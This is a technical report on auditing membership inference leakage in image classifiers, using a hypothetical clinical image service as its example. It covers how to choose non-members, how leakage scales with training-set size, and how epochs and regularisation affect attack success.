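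Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, measured how much a mismatch between members and non-members inflates the result. They express leakage as μ, where telling members from non-members is as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. For a CIFAR-10 model, the audit gave μ = 0.76 with matched non-members, 1.51 when the non-members had strongly altered brightness, and 2.00 when they came from CINIC-10, a similar dataset made mostly of other photographs. At an FPR of 5%, these values mean catching 19%, 45% and 64% of members. Their correction for the mismatch reduced the two inflated figures to 0.42 and 0.59, below the 0.76 measured with matched non-members, so it also removed some real signal.

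Even an official test set can be unsuitable as a source of non-members. Cebere and colleagues studied iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs whose training and test images come from the same camera locations. Classifiers without access to the model separated the two sets with an AUC of up to 0.847. Generated images are not an easy substitute for real non-members either. In another experiment, every classifier they tried separated generated images from real CIFAR-10 photographs, with AUCs of about 0.915 to 0.975.

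The check is to try the same thing deliberately, by predicting membership without the model:

1. Collect features that owe nothing to the release model, such as hospital, scanner, date, image size and file format, together with the numbers that a public image encoder produces for each image.
2. Train a classifier on 80% of the members and non-members to tell the two groups apart.
3. Score the remaining 20%, and rotate until every image has a score from a classifier that did not train on it.
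4. Compute the AUC, and also the TPR at a low FPR, because groups that match on average can still differ in their unusual records.

With 32,000 members and 8,000 non-members, a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart should have an AUC within about 0.007 of 0.5 if the split is random. An AUC of 0.55 would mean that the split is not random, even if it is documented as random. Cebere and colleagues warn against using the release model's own losses or internal representations as features, because real leakage from the model would then look like a difference between the groups. They also point out that passing the test shows only that the classifiers used found no difference.

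*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a related control. It runs the complete attack against a second model that trained on none of the records, and counts as leakage only the attack's success above what it achieves on that model. To do the same, the image service's developer would need a similar classifier from another institution.

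### The same patient on both sides

Random drawing does not protect against duplicates. If a patient has two nearly identical scans and only one goes into the training set, the model will be confident about the other too. The assessor counts the second scan as a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise and the attack appears weaker than it is. iWildCam has the same problem because it contains consecutive frames of the same animal. Cebere and colleagues warn that an audit on such data may report little or no leakage from a model that has memorised its training set. The no-model test would miss this problem, since members and non-members look alike.

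*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in image and other classifiers, close copies largely stand in for the exact record, so attacks identify which one the developer used at near-chance rates. This seriously weakens the evidence in a copyright dispute over one particular file. A patient may care much less which of their scans the model learned from. If the training set covers only people with one disease, an attack that flags a patient's unused scan because another was used has still correctly revealed the diagnosis, even though the result counts as a false alarm.

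The developer should therefore assign whole patients, not images, to the two sides, and check that no patient identifier appears on both. When patients have several images each, this leaves fewer independent non-members. The image service has one image per patient, so its 8,000 held-out images represent 8,000 people. With four images per patient, they would represent 2,000 people, and an FPR of 0.1% would mean wrongly identifying two of them as members.

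Checking identifiers does not catch patients who registered at two clinics, or files that someone copied or re-exported. An assessor can look for these by comparing image embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) retrieves up to 40 candidate duplicates for each non-member and discards the non-member if any of them is too close. No cut-off separates duplicates cleanly, and in one band of distances only about 8% of the pairs were duplicates. Scans resemble one another far more than web pictures do, so somebody would have to look at pairs near the threshold. It is better to search for duplicates before the split, when the developer can keep both copies on the same side. Discarding non-members afterwards changes the mix of images and makes another no-model test necessary.

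### Held-out images that the developer has already used

Held-out images used to choose the epoch or the settings are no longer entirely clean non-members, because the chosen model tends to do slightly better on them than on fresh images. Their low losses produce extra false alarms, so the test understates the leakage. The image service always keeps its final epoch for this reason. The effect is probably small for one choice among ten epochs, but it may not be after hundreds of tuning runs.

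The attack's output does not reveal this fault, so the assessor has to go through the training records and list every decision that used the held-out images. If some images have never been used for anything, the assessor can also check that the average loss on the tuning images is not clearly lower than on the unused ones.

The developer of the image service can avoid the problem without giving up any non-members. It tunes on 28,000 of the 32,000 training images, compares settings on the other 4,000, and then trains the release model on all 32,000 with the chosen settings. The 4,000 become ordinary members, and the 8,000 non-members remain unused in tuning and training. Some developers retrain on all their data. The release model would then have 40,000 members and no non-members, and using later scans as non-members would bring back the problem of different periods.

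### Shadow data unlike the real data

The last fault is in the shadow models' training data. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that even mild mismatches between shadow and target models can shift the scores and inflate the false-positive rate. For example, a threshold that gives one false alarm per thousand on the shadow models may give four per thousand on the release model.

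The assessor can use the held-out images to check for a mismatch between the shadow models and the release model. The assessor sets the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% on the shadow models alone, applies it to the release model, and counts the false alarms among the 8,000 held-out images. The expected count is 8, and the actual count would usually fall between 3 and 14 by chance. Thirty false alarms would point to a mismatch, and zero might too. Comparing the shadow models' training and test losses with those of the release model can help locate the cause. If the shadow images come from another source, the assessor can also use the no-model test to compare them with the service's own images.

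A mismatch is sometimes appropriate, because a real attacker may have only dissimilar data. In that case the assessor should report the attacker's actual FPR and a second result using well-matched shadow data, to show what a better-equipped attacker could do.

### A rule for choosing the split

The developer should split the data at random by patient before any training, then test the release model against the held-out patients. The held-out group should be large enough to produce about ten false alarms at the lowest FPR the assessor will report, which means 10,000 patients for an FPR of 0.1%. The image service has slightly fewer, at 8,000, but this group is still usable if the report gives the number of false alarms and the upper limit on the FPR, and makes no claim about FPRs below 0.1%.

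A half split is better for assessing a training recipe, or when the release model does not exist yet. A four-way split is adequate for comparing attacks, but the assessor should correct its figures before using them in a release decision. If the model already exists and no random non-members are available, the assessor should report the no-model result beside the attack's and treat only a clear excess as evidence of leakage. This comparison cannot show leakage when the no-model classifier already separates the groups almost perfectly. Cebere and colleagues found this with two collections of emails, which their classifiers separated with an AUC of about 0.98. After correction, the lower bound on leakage was zero. The developer should not present that zero as a sign that the model is safe, because it means only that the data could not show whether the model leaks.

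## Training-set size and how to correct for it

If the assessment model was trained on less data than the release model, the assessor needs to know how fast leakage falls as the training set grows to correct the measured risk. The most direct evidence comes from *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2025). It found that, for fine-tuned image classifiers, the attacker's gain is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples per class. The paper also proves this relationship for a much simpler classifier, and the proof shows why leakage falls so slowly.

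### Why one record counts for less

The simple classifier works on vectors, such as those an encoder produces from images. The vectors of each class follow a normal distribution around a true centre m, with a covariance Σ that describes their spread in each direction. Training consists of averaging the S training vectors of each class. The classifier scores a vector x by its inner product with the class average, ⟨x, average⟩, which is larger the more closely the two align. An attacker wants to know whether x was among the S vectors.

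1. If x was in the training set, it makes up 1/S of the average. Its presence raises its own score by ⟨x, x − m⟩/S on average, which is a large amount if x lies far from the centre of its class.
2. The score also varies because the other training vectors are a random draw. The standard deviation of this variation is √(xᵀΣx)/√S.
3. The attacker can tell the two cases apart only as far as the rise stands out from the variation. Dividing one by the other gives the separation r = ⟨x, x − m⟩ / (√S · √(xᵀΣx)), which shrinks as 1/√S.
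4. Member and non-member scores follow two bell curves of almost equal width whose centres are r standard deviations apart. A threshold with an FPR of 0.1% lies 3.09 standard deviations above the non-members' centre, but only 3.09 − r above the members'. In general, TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + r), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.
5. When r is small, TPR − FPR is approximately r times the height of the bell curve at the threshold. That height does not depend on S, so TPR − FPR also shrinks as 1/√S. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line with a slope of −1/2.

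Making the training set ten times as large cuts a record's influence on the average to a tenth. It also cuts the random variation that hides this influence to about a third, so the influence relative to that variation, which the attacker relies on, falls only by a factor of about three.

The approximation in step 5 is worse at low FPRs, where the height of the bell curve changes quickly. For example, a hypothetical record with r = 0.32 at 1,000 vectors per class would have r = 0.18 at 3,200. By the exact formula, its TPR − FPR would fall by a factor of 1.9 at an FPR of 10% and 2.2 at 0.1%, both more than the square root of 3.2, which is 1.8. Slopes at the low FPRs that matter most should therefore be somewhat steeper than −1/2.

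*Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) reaches a similar result when only the average of n records is published. Its leakage score for a typical record is of order d/n, where d is the number of attributes per record, so records with more attributes need a larger set to keep the score the same. The record farthest from the mean is the easiest to identify. The paper's experiments use 5,000 yes-or-no attributes and 1,000 records, so d/n is 5.

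### The fitted law

Tobaben and colleagues tested real classifiers on six image datasets with between 2 and 100 classes. They trained only a single-layer head on the output of ViT-B, a vision transformer pre-trained on a large public image collection. They tuned the batch size, learning rate and number of epochs, then ran LiRA with 256 shadow models, using each model as the target in turn. The table gives the median TPR at an FPR of 0.1% over six repetitions for two of the datasets.

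| Training images per class | Lymph-node tissue, 2 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| 512 | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| 1,024 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 2,048 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 16,384 | 0.3% | not tested |
| 65,536 | 0.2% | not tested |

They then fitted one equation to the results from all six datasets, with S examples per class and C classes:

log₁₀(TPR − FPR) = β_S log₁₀(S) + β_C log₁₀(C) + β₀

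They fitted the equation separately at each FPR. R² is the share of the variation in log₁₀(TPR − FPR) that the equation accounts for. The last column shows how well the same coefficients, without refitting, described heads on a different pre-trained network, ResNet-50.

| FPR | β_S | β_C | β₀ | R², ViT-B | R², ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.506 | 0.090 | 0.314 | 0.952 | 0.907 |
| 1% | −0.555 | 0.182 | 0.083 | 0.946 | 0.854 |
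| 0.1% | −0.627 | 0.300 | −0.173 | 0.930 | 0.790 |

At an FPR of 10%, the slope is almost exactly the −1/2 derived in the proof. It steepens as the FPR falls, and at 0.1% its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.664 to −0.589, which excludes −1/2.

The equation is much better at comparing training-set sizes than at predicting the level of risk. Tobaben and colleagues also tested it on ResNet-50 models in which they trained small adapter layers as well as the head, and judged the predictions good. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, some predictions are wrong by a factor of two or three. For CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, the equation predicts a TPR of 23% with 50 images per class, matching the measured value. With 100 images per class it predicts 15%, but the measured TPR was 7.7%. For the tissue images with 256 per class, it predicts 2.7%, but the measured TPR was 7.6%.

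The equation underestimates the risk for models trained from scratch. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images per class, it predicts a TPR of 1.1% at an FPR of 0.1%, whereas Carlini and colleagues measured 8.4%. Tobaben and colleagues suggest that this is because all the parameters of such a model are learned from the sensitive data, and because the attack by Carlini and colleagues also queried altered copies of each image. The altered copies cannot explain the whole gap, because the TPR was still 5.6% without them. The power law may not hold for large networks trained from scratch, since the proof applies only if the separation r shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, and nobody has shown that it does in such networks.

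For the image service, with 3,200 images in each of 10 classes, the equation gives a TPR of 0.95% at an FPR of 0.1%. This is probably too low, because the service fine-tunes every layer of a pre-trained network and so lies somewhere between the models the equation is based on and models trained from scratch.

### Other experiments on size

Researchers knew that larger training sets reduce leakage well before anyone fitted a slope. *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics* (2020) explains this by overfitting, since a larger set narrows the generalisation gap that simple attacks exploit. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, trained a small ResNet on 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 images. They measured each attack's advantage as its accuracy on a balanced test minus one half. Tripling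 the data cut the best attack's advantage from 0.130 to 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.317 to 0.194 on CIFAR-100. These reductions, by factors of 1.5 and 1.6, are slightly smaller than the 1.7 of a square-root law. Li and colleagues say that earlier work mostly trained on 10,000 images partly because researchers needed the rest for shadow models.

In *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, Hu and Pang (2023) measured a much steeper fall for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, but their result combines the effect of size with that of fewer epochs. They trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 photographs of faces. At an FPR of 10%, their attack's TPR was 100%, above 65% and about 15% respectively, so TPR − FPR fell about elevenfold between 10,000 and 30,000 faces. They ran 500,000 training steps at every size, so training on 30,000 faces used each face a third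 as often as training on 10,000. An assessor who wants to isolate the effect of size should hold the number of epochs fixed, not the number of training steps.

Training-set size can also change which of two models is more vulnerable. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023), a diffusion model was more vulnerable than an older type of image generator when both were trained on few images, but less vulnerable when both were trained on many. A developer who compares two architectures on a small sample could therefore pick the one that leaks more when trained on the full dataset.

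The slope for image classifiers does not apply to text. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), the AUC of the best attack on a language model fell from 0.870 with 10,000 fine-tuning records to 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.724 with 250,000. If the separation had shrunk in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, the AUC at 250,000 would have been about 0.59.

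The choice of attack also affects how steeply the measured risk falls as the training set grows. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) tested fine-tuned image classifiers with 8, 16 and 32 examples per class. From 8 to 32 examples, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 1% fell from 97% to 57%, while the TPR of an attack that uses a single shadow model and needs much less compute fell from 37% to 3%. An assessor who used only the second attack would conclude that a modest increase in data had almost removed the risk.

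### Correcting the image service's figures

The equation applies to TPR − FPR, which this section calls the excess, and so does the correction:

excess at release = excess in the test × (S at release / S in the test)^β_S

The table shows how much a test on a model trained on fewer images per class overstates the excess of the release model, which is trained on 3,200 per class. It gives the overstatement under the theoretical slope and under the slope fitted at an FPR of 0.1%.

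| Images per class in the test | Slope −0.5 | Slope −0.627 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (four equal parts) | 1.79 times | 2.07 times |
| 2,000 (half in, half out) | 1.26 times | 1.34 times |

Suppose the test with 1,000 images per class gives a TPR of 5.0% at an FPR of 0.1%. The excess is 4.9 percentage points. Dividing it by 1.79 and adding back the FPR gives a TPR of 2.8% for the release model, while dividing by 2.07 gives 2.5%. The steeper slope gives the lower estimate, so an assessor who has not measured the slope should use −0.5 to avoid understating the risk.

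Subtracting the FPR from the TPR before correcting for training-set size makes little difference at an FPR of 0.1% but a large one at 10%. For example, a TPR of 19% at an FPR of 10% is an excess of 9 points. With a slope of −0.5, this excess is divided by 1.79, which leaves 5 points and a corrected TPR of 15%. Dividing the whole 19% by 1.79 would give 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

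Jebreel and colleagues argue that attack papers often exaggerate their results by training on small subsets and reserving around half of the data for shadow models. They are right about the direction of the error, but these slopes imply that the half split overstates the image service's excess by only 26% to 34%, which would rarely change a release decision.

A larger training set can also lower each patient's risk while increasing the number of patients an attacker can identify. At an FPR of 0.1%, the fitted equation gives an excess of 1.76% for a model trained on 10,000 patients, or 176 patients identified beyond chance. For the release model, trained on 32,000 patients, the excess is 0.85%, or 272 patients.

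### More classes and rare classes

The number of classes matters in the experiments, especially at low FPRs, although it makes no difference in the proof. The coefficient of 0.300 at an FPR of 0.1% means that having ten times as many classes, with the same number of images in each, doubles the excess. Tobaben and colleagues checked this by drawing random subsets of classes, with 32 images per class. On CIFAR-100, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 3.5% with 2 classes, 12.1% with 8 and 21.1% with 64. The trend is less regular than the one for training-set size. On a set of aerial photographs, for example, the TPR fell from 14.8% with 8 classes to 10.8% with 16.

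Splitting existing classes more finely also leaves fewer images in each. If the image service used its 32,000 images to distinguish 100 conditions instead of 10, there would be 320 images per class. Together, the larger number of classes and the smaller number of images per class would multiply the excess by about 8.5, raising the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 0.95% to about 7%. Adding detailed diagnostic labels to a service therefore affects privacy as well as clinical use.

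The image service has equal classes, but real clinical data rarely do. A patient's protection seems to depend on the number of similar patients in the same class, so patients with a rare disease can remain exposed even in a very large dataset. *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (2024) tested this on models that predict properties of molecules, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. In a small dataset on whether molecules cross the blood-brain barrier, the median TPR for the rarer outcome was about three times the overall TPR. In two larger datasets, it was up to 20 times the overall TPR for some ways of encoding the molecules.

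Based on the fitted slope, a class with 200 images would have nearly six times the excess of a class with 3,200. This is only a rough guide, since Tobaben and colleagues fitted the equation to balanced datasets. It is better to measure each class separately, although the number of held-out images limits how low an FPR the assessor can report. With 800 held-out images per class, an FPR of 1% gives 8 false alarms, so 1% is about the lowest rate the assessor can report. For a class with 50 held-out images, the lowest is about 10%, and the assessor should state this limit next to the figure.

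### The most exposed patients

The proof covers individual records as well as averages, so more data should eventually protect everyone, but the most exposed records would need an impractical amount. Tobaben and colleagues measured the risk of each tissue image separately across 257 models, at an FPR of 10%. When they increased the training set from 16,384 to 65,536 images per class, their risk figure for the image at the 99th percentile halved from 0.22 to 0.11, as expected under a square-root law. For the most exposed image, it fell only from 0.77 to 0.49. The fitted slope for the maximum risk, over all the sizes they tried, was −0.27.

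They then estimated how many images per class would bring the TPR down to the most that DP with ε = 1 allows, which is 27% at an FPR of 10%. In a two-class task, the average image needed 160 per class and the most exposed image needed 7 million. The second figure is a hundred times beyond their largest experiment, so its exact value means little, but no hospital is likely to have a labelled class close to that size. At a stricter FPR of 0.1%, even the average image needs 19,000 images per class with two classes and about 41,000 with ten, compared with the image service's 3,200. None of these sizes provides a guarantee, and a model trained with DP at ε = 1 would leak far less than the limit allows.

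These patients probably have unusual scans, because a record's influence in step 1 of the proof grows with its distance from the centre of its class. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025), the vulnerable records were often noisy or hard to classify. A size correction to the average provides very little information about these patients' risk, so the assessor should not use it to lower the figure for any one of them.

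The law also assumes that the attacker knows the record under attack and the general population, but not the rest of the training set. Tobaben and colleagues warn that the law may fail against an attacker who knows other training records, because part of the protection comes from the attacker's uncertainty about them. An insider could have this knowledge.

### Fitting the slope on the developer's own data

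A borrowed slope can be wrong for a particular service, so an assessor who needs a correction should measure the slope by training at two or three sizes. For the image service, this could work as follows:

1. Choose 500, 1,000 and 2,000 images per class. At each size, draw a random pool twice as large and train every model on a random half of it.
2. Keep the architecture, the ten epochs and all other settings as in the deployed configuration.
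3. Run the same strong attack at each size and record the excess at the chosen FPR.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the excess and of the size, and extend it to 3,200.

If the excess is 4.6%, 2.9% and 1.8% at the three sizes, the slope is −0.68. Going from 2,000 to 3,200 images per class then divides the excess by 1.37, which leaves 1.3%. Adding back the FPR of 0.1% gives a TPR of about 1.4%.

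Two sizes are enough to fit a line, but a third helps to show whether the line is reliable. On CIFAR-10, Tobaben and colleagues measured a TPR that rose from 6.7% at 64 images per class to 8.2% at 128, even though it fell clearly over the whole range. An assessor with only those two points would have concluded that more data increases the risk. Errors in the slope matter less when the extrapolation is short. If the excess at 500 images were 20% too high, the slope would be off by about 0.13, which would change the estimate for 3,200 images by 6% when extrapolating from 2,000 images and by 16% when extrapolating from 1,000.

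*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that drawing shadow datasets from one fixed pool inflates the estimated vulnerability. For this reason, the pool in step 1 grows with the training set and is always twice its size. This does not remove the bias, but the bias should vary less between training sizes than if all three drew on the same 40,000 images.

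With 256 models at each size, the three tests would use as much compute as 280 training runs of the release model, more than the 256 runs needed to attack it directly with shadow models of the same size. With 64 models at each size, the tests would use the compute of 70 runs, but the attack would be noisier. Fitting the slope is therefore mainly useful when the release model does not exist yet, when the developer has already tested a smaller model, or when the developer expects to retrain on more patients. If the developer later tests the release model directly, the assessor should compare the result with the extended line. A measured excess well above the line would mean either that the slope was wrong or that something other than training-set size changed between the assessment and the release.

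## Epochs, stopping rules and regularisation

When a release model leaks more than expected for its training-set size, the assessor should first check the training budget. A developer can triple the number of epochs by changing one setting and see almost no change in test accuracy, even though the model has become much easier to attack.

### Why confidence keeps rising after accuracy levels off

Each training step changes the parameters in proportion to the slope of the loss. For the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class, the slope with respect to that class's score (the network's output before conversion to probabilities) is −(1 − p). The slope has size 0.4 when p is 0.6 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. It never reaches zero, so training keeps raising the model's confidence on members long after it has learned to classify them correctly. Confidence on non-members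 changes only as a side effect of these updates.

Suppose that after 10 epochs a model gives a member and a similar non-member the same confidence of 0.80 in the correct class. After 50 epochs it gives the member 0.998 and the non-member 0.85. The model classifies both images correctly at both points, so the accuracy gap stays at zero. On the logit scale that LiRA uses, both images score 1.4 after 10 epochs, but after 50 the member scores 6.2 and the non-member 1.7.

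Test loss can also rise while test accuracy stays flat. If the model misclassifies a non-member image and its confidence in the correct class then falls from 0.3 to 0.01, the image still counts as one error, but its loss rises from 1.2 to 4.6.

In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained models on location and shopping records for between 10 and 100 epochs and found that membership inference attacks became more precise and identified more members as the number of epochs rose. In their *ML-Doctor* experiments on two sets of face images, Liu and colleagues found that membership inference also improved with more epochs, but levelled off after about 100. Attribute inference hardly changed, so an assessor should not expect shorter training to reduce it.

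The levelling-off may be partly due to their training schedule. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, to a tenth after 50 epochs and to a hundredth after 100, so later epochs probably changed the models very little. Repetition has a similar effect in language models. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), the attack's AUC was 0.744 after two epochs on half the data and 0.620 after one epoch on all of it.

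### Three training recipes compared

Jebreel and Sánchez measured how much the training recipe matters on four datasets. Two were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The others were GTSRB, which has 51,839 photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes, and Purchase-100, which has 197,324 shopping records in 100 classes. For each combination of dataset and recipe, they trained 256 models on random halves of the data and attacked each in turn with LiRA. They compared these recipes:

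- **Standard.** This copies the setup of the original LiRA experiments, with up to 100 epochs from scratch and weak weight decay (0.0005). Images get random flips, crops and Cutout, which blanks out a square.
- **Regularised.** This adds rotations and colour changes, replaces Cutout with CutMix, and uses 10% dropout and a weight decay of 0.001. The shopping records get 50% dropout and no augmentation.
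- **Fine-tuned.** This starts from EfficientNet-V2, an image network pre-trained on ImageNet, and trains it for 5 epochs with the same augmentation, 25% dropout and a weight decay of 0.05.

| Dataset and recipe | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 99.9% | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.27% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 98.8% | 94.1% | 1.88 | 2.72% |
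| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 97.0% | 1.36 | 0.52% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 96.8% | 69.3% | 10.16 | 15.79% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 79.8% | 68.2% | 1.50 | 3.10% |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | 92.7% | 83.6% | 1.84 | 2.37% |
| GTSRB, standard | 99.3% | 98.7% | 1.37 | 0.27% |
| GTSRB, fine-tuned | 99.3% | 98.9% | 1.01 | 0.11% |
| Purchase-100, standard | 99.7% | 94.9% | 1.70 | 4.49% |
| Purchase-100, regularised | 96.7% | 93.2% | 1.22 | 0.83% |

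On CIFAR-10, regularisation cut the TPR by nearly three quarters, and test accuracy rose slightly. The accuracy gap shrank only from 6.3 to 4.7 points, but geometric mean confidence on training images fell from 99.7% to 87%, much closer to the 78% on new images.

The reductions are slightly overstated, because the best version of the attack depends on the training recipe. LiRA can estimate the spread of its bell curves separately for each record or use one pooled estimate for all records. Separate estimates caught more members under the standard recipe (10.3% against 9.1%), but the pooled estimate did better against the regularised models (3.5% against 2.7%) and the fine-tuned ones (0.83% against 0.52%). With the better version in each case, regularisation cut the TPR by a factor of 2.9 instead of 3.8, and fine-tuning by 12 instead of 20. An assessor testing a well-regularised model should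 run both versions. Jebreel and Sánchez also set the attack's thresholds on the target model, and its positive flags became less reliable when they took the thresholds from shadow models and used realistic base rates.

The fine-tuned recipe changes the network as well as the training. A closer match to the image service is the ResNet-18 that Jebreel and Sánchez fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, for which they measured a TPR of 0.78% and a loss ratio of 1.24. Each model had about 2,500 images per class, so the square-root rule gives a TPR of about 0.7% for 3,200 images per class. This is slightly below the 0.95% from the fitted equation of Tobaben and colleagues, although that equation might have been expected to give too low a figure for a model with every layer fine-tuned. Dropout, augmentation and weight decay may explain the difference, though clinical images could behave differently from small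 photographs.

### What each technique contributes

Augmentation changes an image at random each time the model trains on it, so the model cannot fit one exact version. CutMix also mixes the labels. If a patch pasted from another image covers 30% of the original, the training target becomes 70% for the original's class and 30% for the patch's class, which penalises confidence close to 1. Dropout makes it harder for the network to store an image in a few units. Weight decay shrinks the parameters at every step, which limits confidence because extreme confidence requires large scores.

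Jebreel and Sánchez separated these effects by training 22 versions of a small network, WideResNet-28-2, on CIFAR-10 and attacking each one with the pooled version of LiRA. The table gives some of the results. Each row that names a single change shows a change to the same baseline, which uses flips, crops and Cutout, no dropout and a weight decay of 0.0005.

| Training | Loss ratio | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
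|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 714 | 93.0% | 8.47% |
| Flips, crops and Cutout | 26.1 | 93.8% | 5.93% |
| Rotation, colour changes and CutMix in place of Cutout | 1.59 | 93.7% | 1.87% |
| 10% dropout | 5.06 | 92.8% | 3.21% |
| 25% dropout | 3.07 | 92.2% | 2.24% |
| 50% dropout | 1.75 | 90.0% | 1.01% |
| Weight decay 0.005 | 2.10 | 92.2% | 1.39% |
| Weight decay 0.05 | 1.00 | 18.9% | 0.10% |
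| Rotation, colour changes, CutMix, 10% dropout, weight decay 0.001 | 1.42 | 93.2% | 1.21% |

Stronger augmentation cut the TPR by about two thirds with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout had to reach 25% for a similar effect, and it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. A clinical developer cannot simply copy the augmentations, because flipping a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side, and changing the colours in a photograph of a skin lesion may remove diagnostic information.

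Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, measured a much larger effect. They trained ResNet-18 models on 30,000 CIFAR images and attacked them with LiRA. Without augmentation, the TPR was 19.56% at an FPR of 0.1%, and test accuracy was 76.6%. With random cropping alone, the TPR fell to 0.73% and accuracy rose to 84.3%. With all their techniques combined, the TPR was 0.18% and accuracy was 89.2%.

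With only flips and crops, Rahmani and colleagues measured a TPR of 0.33%, whereas Jebreel and Sánchez measured 8.47%. Their networks and training sets differed, but the more likely reason for the gap is how far training went. Rahmani and colleagues' model classified 92.9% of its training images correctly. Jebreel and Sánchez's models had an average training loss of 0.0004, which means almost complete confidence on nearly every member. Augmentation seems to slow memorisation more than it prevents it, so a long enough run can undo much of the protection. An assessor therefore cannot take a reduction factor from a paper and apply it to a model trained for a different length of time.

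Better predictions do not guarantee less leakage. Fracarolli, Staniek and Riezler (2025), in *Embedding-Space Data Augmentation to Prevent Membership Inference Attacks in Clinical Time Series*, trained models to forecast the measurements of intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, a hospital database. MixUp, which blends pairs of records, gave the lowest test error but reduced the ratio of the attack's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate only from 3.55 to 3.23. Artificial records designed to confuse the attack reduced the ratio to 1.43.

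That second reduction is less reassuring than it looks. The attack flags every record whose loss is below the average training loss. According to their figures, it flagged about 66% of members and 19% of non-members in the original model, and about 92% and 64% after the defence. The ratio fell because the false-positive rate more than tripled. A per-record attack at a low FPR might still have identified some patients.

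### Stopping early

Rahmani and colleagues also attacked one model at six points during training:

| Checkpoint | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 67.4% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 68.3% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 72.3% | 4.60% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 73.2% | 8.31% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 75.7% | 14.63% |
| 6 | 100% | 76.8% | 18.28% |

Stopping at checkpoint 2 would have removed almost all the measured leakage but lowered test accuracy by 8.5 points. Cropping did much better, with 84.3% accuracy and a TPR of 0.73%. Early stopping sacrifices little performance only when test performance has already levelled off, as it had for Askari and Golnari's chest X-ray classifiers, which diagnosed equally well after 5 and 30 epochs.

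The choice of metric for early stopping also matters. Jebreel and Sánchez's standard recipe stopped training after 20 epochs without improvement and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 models still ended with a loss ratio of 71. Accuracy can rise by tenths of a point for many epochs while the model's confidence on members keeps increasing. A rule based on validation loss would usually stop sooner, because that loss rises when the model becomes more confident in its mistakes.

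Stopping partway through a long run may also come too late for the people whose records are most exposed. *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained image classifiers for 400 epochs, saved a checkpoint every 10 epochs, and used 20 shadow models to estimate the TPR and FPR for each record at each checkpoint. More than 70% of the records that were vulnerable at the end of training were already vulnerable by epoch 150. On CIFAR-10, about 13% of the low-risk records became highly vulnerable in the fastest 10-epoch interval.

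Records that were hard to learn were the most exposed. In the largest network, the correlation between a record's vulnerability and the model's uncertainty about it was 0.81. Training with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that looks for parameters whose neighbours also give a low loss, reduced the peak rate at which records became highly vulnerable from 2.7% to 0.9%.

With 20 shadow models, each record's TPR is estimated from only about ten models that trained on it, so the change in any single record's TPR over training is noisy. The first checkpoint came at epoch 10, by which time the image service has already finished training. The experiment therefore cannot show when the service's patients become exposed, but it gives a reason to assess hard scans separately even if the average risk is low.

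### The loss ratio as a warning sign

The developer can compute the loss ratio after every epoch from two averages, without running an attack or training shadow models. Across 41 configurations, Jebreel and Sánchez found that models with larger ratios were generally easier to attack with LiRA, and that models with ratios below 2 were much less vulnerable.

Both averages should come from unaltered images with dropout switched off. Augmentation and dropout usually raise the training loss that software reports during a run. Dividing by that figure would make the ratio too low and hide the overconfidence the developer is looking for.

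Small differences in the ratio are a poor guide to the TPR. On CIFAR-100, the regularised models had a lower ratio than the fine-tuned ones (1.50 against 1.84) but a higher TPR (3.10% against 2.37%). The standard Purchase-100 models had a ratio of 1.70 but a TPR of 4.49%, well above the 2.72% of the regularised CIFAR-10 models, whose ratio was 1.88. Very large ratios are also hard to compare, because dividing by a training loss close to zero exaggerates small changes. In the WideResNet experiments, adding Cutout cut the ratio from 714 to 26 but the TPR only from 8.47% to 5.93%.

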